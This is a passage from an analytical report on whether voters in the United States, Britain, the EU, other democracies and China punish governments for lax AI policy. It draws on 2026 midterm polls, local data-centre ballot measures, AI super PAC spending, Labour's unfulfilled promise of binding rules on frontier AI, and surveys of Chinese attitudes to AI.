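If the fear is mostly a way of complaining, a government can ignore it. If it is sincere but inactive, it is what political scientists call latent opinion, views that an event or a political opponent could stir up. Jain compares it to opinion on abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that the ruling would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison is useful but limited, because abortion voters in 2022 were angry about a specific decision and already knew which party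 had wanted it.

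## Did AI cost anyone votes in the American elections of 2026?

AI probably cost some Republican candidates votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, mainly because voters were angry about data centres. But no result clearly shows that a member of Congress lost votes for being lax on frontier AI. Hardly anyone told pollsters that AI was the main reason for their vote, though in local votes held solely on a data centre, people almost always opposed it.

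*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. In September, the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and President Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicted that this position would hurt him politically. It cited a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump's voters thought this almost certain. Republicans therefore had many worried supporters to lose. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which fits the prediction, but voters had many other reasons to be angry.

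### What voters said decided their vote

About 4 in 10 of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, put AI's share at 1% in a webinar, as reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

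*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects results from other pollsters, who asked voters directly about AI or data centres and got much higher figures. The last column of the table applies the earlier estimate that a group of voters can cut a candidate's lead by at most a third of the group's share of the electorate.

| Poll | What voters said | Share | Largest possible fall in lead |
|---|---|---|---|
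| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% | 0.3 points |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% | 1 point |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial factor | 23% | 7.7 points |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | about 25% | 8.3 points |

A fall of 1 point or less would change the winner in very few races, while a fall of about 8 points would change it in most close ones. A TrueDot experiment helps to choose between these two figures. TrueDot asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Evidently, many people will say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did.

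OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and would benefit from a low figure. That might have affected which questions TrueDot asked, but it can't easily explain a 24-point difference between two halves of the same sample.

NBC's figures also suggest that the share of voters who called AI "crucial" overstates how many votes it changed. Another 33% called AI and data centres a major factor, for a total of 56%. But 90% called government corruption crucial or major, as did 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. The average voter therefore put almost four of these five issues in one of the two categories. Someone who names four reasons for voting Democratic would probably still have voted that way with three.

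The 1% may be too low because it leaves out second choices, and it doesn't measure what people want from the politicians they elected. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies. In TrueDot's survey, 10% wanted Washington to prioritise data centres in 2027, over three times the share who had voted mainly on that issue.

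### Why data centres lost almost every local vote

Voters decided 41 local contests on data centres on the same day, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures restricting data centres or expressing opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped companies build them. Lundry, who built an online tracker for these votes, counted 47 measures, of which the restricting side won 46, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

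In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned every one by about 80%.

A Republican in Wilmington could vote against the rezonings and for every Republican on the same ballot. National exit polls suggest that many people did something similar. In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that Republicans who opposed one still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

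In Wlezien's model, a local measure gives the data centre all the weight, and a voter who barely cares counts as much as one who has campaigned for months. An 80% vote therefore shows which side people are on, but not how many would abandon a senator over the issue, so Cygnal's 1% is consistent with the landslides.

The local votes are weak evidence of concern about AI catastrophe, because people can oppose a data centre without fearing the AI systems that run in it. When TrueDot asked respondents what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% AI harms, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Even voters who mainly fear extinction do not make AI much safer by keeping a data centre out of Wilmington, because the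 company can build elsewhere and its systems remain untested.

Fear of AI may still have contributed to the result. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the webinar with Buchanan, argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, some participants called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Testing frontier systems for dangerous capabilities would not address these worries about AI.

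The size of the majority also depended on what the measure would do. Lundry's averages leave out one measure, in Perry, Ohio, that set financial conditions on data centres and passed with 87% of the vote.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
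| Pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that never mentions data centres | 5 | 51% |

A rule requiring safety tests for frontier AI most resembles the measure in the last row. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. This was the restricting side's only defeat. Five measures in small places are weak evidence, and without Harwood the average rises to 57%. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the 86% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards would all vote for a particular set of rules.

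Opposition to data centres also seems to rise the closer they are to voters' homes. Stockton University found that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The danger from an untested AI system isn't tied to a particular place, so it lacks the local presence that made data centres so unpopular.

### Campaign money and win rates

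Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy during the campaign. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

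Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Its opponents seem to have spent more, even allowing for what it spent in the last few weeks. This weakens the claim that the industry drowned out the case for regulation in the election.

Both sides could claim strong results in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one.

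These figures mean little, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, gives the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. According to White, candidates backed by AI super PACs also won every safe race, while most of the money those super PACs spent in competitive races went to losers.

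The AI networks mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows four races that Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, lists among the most competitive.

| Race | Candidate backed | Network | Spending | Result |
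|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future and an allied group | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
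| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

About 95% of Leading the Future's money in these races went to losing candidates, but so did about 76% of Public First's. Party predicts the results better than AI policy does. The only Democrat won, and three of the four Republicans lost, including one whom the safety campaigners supported. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that safety PACs "won big", but in a year this good for Democrats, any group that mostly backed them would have done well.

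Voters may not have known that AI policy was at stake. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. In one, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", the movement behind Trump, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who responded to either advertisement were not expressing a view about AI.

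### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight over AI took place in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

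If Leading the Future's advertisements caused Bores's defeat, the race shows that an industry can punish a politician for backing strict AI rules. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so the balance of AI money can't explain the result on its own. His opponents' advertisements would need to have been much more effective, or he would need to have been well behind already.

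The money spent to support Bores may also have hurt him. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher, who told the two big AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). A voter who disliked technology companies spending on the race could reasonably have preferred Lasher, whatever she thought of the RAISE Act.

Another possibility is that AI made little difference because the two leading candidates had similar positions on it. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If voters saw the two as equally strict, even those who cared most about AI had to choose between them on other grounds, such as experience or local issues. This explanation seems the most plausible. If it is right, the contest is not evidence of whether voters punish laxity, since neither leading candidate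 favored a lax approach.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He had an interest in seeing his defeat that way, but Leading the Future was cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million available.

### Races that data centres may have influenced

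In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Lundry cites an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". CBS News (2026) found that Ohio voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown.

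That finding is weaker evidence than it sounds. If about three quarters of voters in a state oppose data centres, whoever wins the state will probably win among those voters, even if nobody votes on the issue. Brown also led heavily among independents, younger voters and people who rated the economy badly. The memo is better evidence, because Husted's own side had no reason to exaggerate the problem in private.

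Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate seat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and attacked her for being backed by the AI industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data centre approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also become more sceptical of data centres before the vote. But Democrats also won in Kansas, another state that had long looked out of reach for them, so a national swing could explain much of these results.

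Candidates expected the subject to win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at a cost of perhaps $60 million. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep attacking it, but it makes a good argument that campaigns test messages before spending this much on them. The most common theme was that technology companies raise living costs or buy influence in Washington, though some candidates warned about AI's dangers.

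Commentators disagree about how much this mattered. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on exit polls in which a majority said data centres were a top issue, but TrueDot's experiment casts doubt on answers of that kind. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that people did not vote solely on AI, but that it was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption.

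Hashim judges that this was not "the AI election" and that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The polls are consistent with this for the national result. They are less decisive about individual states, because 3% of voters could change the winner where the margin is below a point. Ohio and South Carolina were not that close. By the earlier estimate, overturning the result would have required about 15% of voters in Ohio and 13% in South Carolina to be willing to vote on data centres, even if all of them noticed and blamed the Republican.

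### Did anyone in Congress pay for laxity on frontier AI?

Husted comes closest to an example, but the charge against him was about data centres. To show that a sitting member of Congress lost votes for neglecting frontier safety, researchers would need to find one who did worse than similar colleagues because of it. That is difficult because the parties differ on AI. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes a *Newsweek* scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 for AI sceptics to 5 for boosters. On data centres, the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97. When a Republican loses in a bad year for Republicans, voters could be punishing the party, its support for data centres or something else.

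Candidates divided less clearly over frontier safety than over data centres. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a member of Congress who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A voter who inferred his position on frontier AI from who paid for the advertisements would have got it wrong.

A few candidates campaigned on the most extreme risks. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he called "the existential crisis of our time". But the incumbent, also a Democrat, was not running, so voters could not use the race to remove a senator for being lax on AI.

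The polls allow a rough estimate of how many votes frontier AI could have moved. At the low end, 1% of voters said AI drove their vote. In The Argument's June poll, about a third of the people who ranked AI among their top two issues thought human extinction was likely. If the same share of the 1% did, they would make up 0.3% of voters and could lower a candidate's lead by about 0.1 points. At the high end, about 25% called AI data centres crucial. If 15% of them were mainly worried about AI harms, as in TrueDot's survey, they would make up nearly 4% of voters and could lower the lead by about 1.2 points.

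The high estimate is almost certainly too high, because "AI harms" includes lost jobs and faked videos as well as catastrophe, and most people who called data centres crucial had several other reasons for their vote. A penalty between the two estimates could still have made a member of Congress lose a very close race, but no one could detect that effect in the results.

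## Would voters in Britain and other democracies punish lax AI policy?

British voters do not seem to have punished their government for lax AI policy so far. Labour won power in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and by December 2026 it had not passed any. Like Americans, most people in Britain and other democracies tell pollsters they want governments to regulate AI, but they care more about other issues. A party that campaigned on AI regulation might change this, especially in countries where small parties can win seats.

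### What Britons think about AI and about rules

In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Opinion has worsened slowly. A Deltapoll survey of 2,055 adults in June, published by King's College London (2026), found that 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023.

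Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), asked a similar question that month and found that 38% saw more risks than benefits, while 13% saw more benefits. That leaves 49% on neither side, compared with 14% in the Deltapoll survey, probably because the ONS offered a middle answer. Perhaps half of Britons therefore have no firm view of AI. In Chaudoin's trade experiment, people without a view seemed to react most to a broken agreement, though the evidence was weak.

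In an earlier survey, researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The share may be higher now, since YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology.

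Support for rules is much broader. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024. Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

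Campaigners get similar figures. In a January 2025 YouGov poll paid for by ControlAI, a group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, 87% of Britons supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In a 2026 survey reported by Euronews (2026), 66% wanted tighter regulation of AI companies.

The social research organisation NatCen (2025) found that support for AI regulation was equally high on the left and the right, although right-wing people were more likely to think the benefits of AI outweigh their concerns.

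People can support regulation without knowing whether their government has introduced any. A 2025/26 survey by the British science ministry, DSIT, found that 97% of adults had heard of AI, but having heard of AI is much easier than knowing whether Parliament has passed a law on frontier models. In Australia, Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), which is campaign research, found that 69% preferred strict rules to minimal ones. Only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute, so many Australians would probably not notice if the government closed it.

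### Where AI ranks in Britain

The Ipsos Issues Index is the standard measure of what Britons care about. For the *Issues Index January 2026* (2026), Ipsos interviewers telephoned 1,004 adults and asked them to name, in their own words, the most important issue facing Britain and then other important issues. The index therefore counts second choices, which American one-answer questions miss, but respondents get no list to remind them of issues they have forgotten.

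Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain*, published on 20 November 2026, reports that 37% of respondents mentioned immigration, 37% inflation, 31% the economy, 18% defence and foreign affairs, and 17% the National Health Service. AI was not in the top five, so at most 17% mentioned it, and the share may be far lower.

The index can move quickly. Mentions of inflation rose by 7 points in a month. Among Labour supporters, whose votes the party could lose, they rose by 16 points, from 28% to 44%. A 7-point rise in mentions of AI, starting from almost nothing, would still have left AI outside the top five. The November results therefore rule out a surge on the scale of immigration, but not a smaller rise.

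Some people may express worry about AI as concern about other issues, as seems to happen in the United States. The share of adults who told the ONS that employment was an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. Fear of losing work to AI may explain part of this rise, and so may a job market that is weak for other reasons. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) found that energy bills and the environment were prominent worries about data centres, as they are for Americans.

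### The promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise shared a sentence with one to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won nearly two thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the votes. The new government set out its plans in the King's Speech that July and said it would look for suitable legislation on powerful models, but no such bill followed.

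The government was still undecided about AI rules in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

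The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its release. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed to see new models before release.

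Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, responded on 30 November by warning that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also cited £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. In Fearon's terms, the government was sinking costs rather than tying its hands.

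A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview. His main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

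It is hard to say whether Labour has broken its promise, because the manifesto gave no deadline and the next general election is not due until 2029. The government can also point to a partial substitute. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers added to a cyber security bill in October. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it and ministers use it, Britain will have some binding control over frontier developers, though the manifesto led voters to expect something more public than a late amendment.

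Ministers also have several ways to avoid blame. Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester when Labour made the promise, so he can treat it as his predecessor's. Reynolds blamed competition between the United States and China. This excuse resembles the one that worked in Levy and colleagues' experiment, but an expert committee with a Labour majority disputes it. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain.

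Polls have not yet shown voters punishing the government for its AI policy. In Ipsos' *Political Pulse* (2026), a survey of 1,137 adults on 6–9 November, 41% viewed Burnham favourably and 34% unfavourably. He was the only one of nine politicians whom more people liked than disliked, even though Labour had by then left its promise unfulfilled for over two years. The poll did not measure how many people would have liked him more if he had introduced an AI bill, and it was taken before Reynolds rejected one.

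That rejection probably received more attention than the manifesto promise ever did. The BBC broadcast it, and the Press Association, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* reported it. An opposition party could use this, because the prime minister had called the danger urgent six days before his minister ruled out the law. But the party would have difficulty persuading voters who are thinking about inflation that this matters.

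### The refusal to sign in Paris

At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

This tested only the policy cost, because Britain had never promised to sign, so nobody could accuse ministers of breaking their word. They did, however, appear to be retreating from the leading role Britain took when it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023.

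It was also a poor test of whether voters punish lax policy. The declaration created no binding duties, and people who worried about catastrophe criticised it for saying too little about the most dangerous systems, so they had no strong reason to be angry that Britain had not signed it. Those who did object were mostly defending international cooperation or worried that Britain was following Donald Trump.

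British newspapers and broadcasters reported the refusal on 11 February. The next day Trump announced that he and Vladimir Putin would begin talks on ending the war in Ukraine, a much bigger foreign story. News of the refusal had little time to reach people who do not follow AI.

Elections offer no clear evidence that voters punish lax AI policy. On 1 May 2025 Labour lost a parliamentary by-election in Runcorn and Helsby to Reform UK, a right-wing party, by six votes. Labour would have held the seat if four Reform voters had chosen it instead, so almost any issue could have been decisive, including the government's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. But no poll could identify four such voters, and Labour's support had been falling since soon after the 2024 election for reasons unrelated to AI.

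### The European Union's delayed rules

The EU has gone further than Britain by passing a law, the AI Act of 2024, so its experience can show what happens when a government delays existing rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, by up to 16 months. In 2026 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to a delay.

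Europeans had given no sign of wanting less regulation. In a 2025 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme, 84% said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

Most of the reaction came from organised groups. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a pause. In November, over 100 civil society groups and trade unions signed a letter against the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital rules. This looks like what Culpepper calls quiet politics, with lobbyists on both sides and few voters paying attention.

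Voters angry about the delay would also have struggled to find someone to punish. They do not elect the Commission, and the next European Parliament election is in 2029. A German who objected could vote against her national government, but that was only one of the 27 governments that had to approve the delay.

The delay may not count as lax conduct on frontier AI. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the postponement left them in place. Someone who feared an AI catastrophe could reasonably have been unconcerned about a later deadline for recruitment software.

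### How democracies compare

Concern about AI varies between democracies. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about it. The figure was about 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea, the lowest of any country surveyed. South Korea's main AI law took effect in January 2026, and the government gave companies at least a year before it would impose fines. With so few people worried, ministers had little reason to fear a public backlash over this leniency.

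Demand for rules is more uniform. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of these, 70% thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

Both surveys let people ask for rules without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead ran an experiment that made people choose between invented proposals for regulating AI. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, nine pairs of proposals each: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, let either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally.

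People in all six countries below favoured safety over innovation, most strongly in Britain, Germany and the United States. The table also shows their other preferences and the share who failed an attention check.

| Country | Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Who should write the rules | National or international rules | Failed the attention check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.54 | Governments | International | 38% |
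| United States | 5.40 | Governments | No clear preference | 43% |
| Germany | 5.30 | Governments | International | 40% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Firms, slightly | International | 41% |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference | International | 28% |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference | International | 53% |

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, the figures imply that safety won by roughly 60 to 40.

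A 60–40 split is a real majority, but far smaller than the 87% or 88% who back safety laws when the question mentions no alternative. The preference also seems shallow. Being listed first helped a proposal win by 56 to 44, whatever it contained. Lundgren and Tallberg balanced the order, so this did not distort their results, and people who passed the attention check gave similar answers. But opinions that shift this much with the order of the proposals are unlikely to decide many votes.

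If 60% of the people willing to vote on AI wanted safety and 40% wanted innovation, they would lower a government's lead by only a fifth as much as a united group would. For a group of 6%, that means 0.4 points instead of 2. The real group would probably be less evenly divided, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky favour safety more strongly, and these people are more likely to vote on the issue.

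Before the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that their country should work with others to solve global problems, "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". Those who agreed (5 to 7) preferred international AI rules more strongly than those who disagreed (1 to 3). This suggests that the audience for an international AI pledge partly consists of people who favour international cooperation in general. They would be most likely to resent a breach, while people who put sovereignty first might welcome one.

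The question does not mention AI, and respondents did not have to say which powers they would give up. The experiment did not cover frontier models or broken promises.

People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, which may help to explain why governments are more relaxed than their voters. Most ministers and their advisers belong to this group, and may underrate the public's wish for caution if they judge it by the people around them.

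### What would make punishment likelier

Proportional voting would help a small group of voters win seats. The Netherlands fills 150 parliamentary seats in proportion to votes, so a party needs only about 0.7% of the vote to win one. In 2006 the Party for the Animals won two seats with 1.8%, although presumably few Dutch voters thought animal welfare was the country's main problem. If 2% of Dutch voters backed a party devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, it would win about three seats. In Germany, where parties generally need 5% to enter parliament, a party with the same share would win none.

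A tiny party winning a few seats does not in itself punish a government, though, because the government can ignore that party unless it needs those seats for a majority. Coalitions also make it harder to assign responsibility, since each partner can blame another for a lapse.

Britain's system is less predictable. When several parties compete, a candidate can win a seat with a third of the vote or less, so small losses may unseat a member of parliament. But a Labour voter who leaves over AI may choose a party with no chance of winning the seat, which cuts Labour's lead only half as much as a switch to the runner-up would.

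A party closely identified with the issue, as the German Greens were with nuclear power, would probably make more difference than the voting system. No large British party has a comparable record on frontier AI, and much of the pressure for a law comes from Labour's own MPs. A voter who agrees with Liam Byrne that the government is too lax can hardly express that by voting Labour, and has no obvious alternative. Because left-wing and right-wing voters support regulation equally, any opposition party could take up the cause without offending its supporters, but for the same reason none has a special incentive to.

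A strong attentive public makes it more likely that somebody notices a lapse. Britain has one, including a parliamentary committee that lists the gaps in the law and a government institute that tests frontier systems. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, has also called for testing before release to become normal. These experts and officials can start a scandal but cannot make voters care about it. Britain has had expert scrutiny for several years, but AI has not reached voters' top five issues.

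In a country without frontier AI firms, fewer voters would owe their jobs to the industry, so fewer would reward a government for leaving it alone. But Reynolds's argument is much more persuasive in a country that depends on foreign models. An American president could not plausibly claim that regulating American companies would cut the country off from their products. Constantin notes that British officials also fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator.

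People in countries on the periphery of the AI industry do not clearly demand more from their governments, either. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and South Africans had no clear preference. Both groups did want international rules, as did the British. That preference suits the British government, because Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that its policy is now to wait for an international agreement. Voters who prefer international rules may accept the delay, at least until the G20 talks fail or produce a compact too vague to break. One of Burnham's four proposed guardrails is that "AI does what we want", and it is hard to see how a voter could tell whether a government had breached it.

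## Could the Chinese public make its government pay for lax AI conduct?

The Chinese public could probably punish its government for AI harms that people experience directly, such as lost jobs or fatal accidents. It is much less likely to punish the government for breaking a promise to foreigners about testing frontier AI. Fairly few Chinese people see loss of control over AI as a serious threat, nobody can vote the Communist Party out, and many would side with their government in a dispute with the United States. Officials and scientists who follow AI closely are more likely to notice a broken promise, but they have little power or reason to punish it.

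### Optimism and worry

Chinese people are among the most optimistic about AI in cross-national surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of about 30 countries, in which respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI. Fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. In Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*, Zilan Qian reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

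People sound less certain when a survey lets them express mixed feelings. *中国公民对人工智能的认知及态度分析* (an analysis of Chinese citizens' understanding of AI and attitudes to it; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 national survey of 15,149 people aged 18 to 69, about a third of whom answered face to face and the rest online. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 48.4% said they were as worried as they were hopeful, and only 31.6% were more hopeful than worried. But 83.2% were confident in China's development of AI. Many people had little to base an opinion on, since 13.2% knew nothing about AI and only 12.5% said they understood it at least fairly well.

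Qian argues that polls cannot distinguish enthusiasm for AI from fear of being left behind. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that they had to adapt to any large change before it pushed them aside. Someone who thinks this way may call AI beneficial because she sees no alternative to using it. Liu (2026), in *AI会不会抢走工作？* (Will AI take our jobs?), reports a Tencent and Fudan University survey that fits this account. In it, 62% of respondents worried about being replaced by people who understand AI better, more than worried about being replaced by AI itself.

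The government encourages optimism about AI. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites an unnamed survey in which 69% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggests stronger legal safeguards as one possible reason for this optimism. If people believe the state already has AI under control, they have less reason to look for lapses.

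### Loss of control and extinction

Few surveys in China cover the most extreme risks. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Only 17.3% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 63.7% were not. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. More students opposed a six-month worldwide pause on developing large AI systems (43.3%) than supported it (35.2%).

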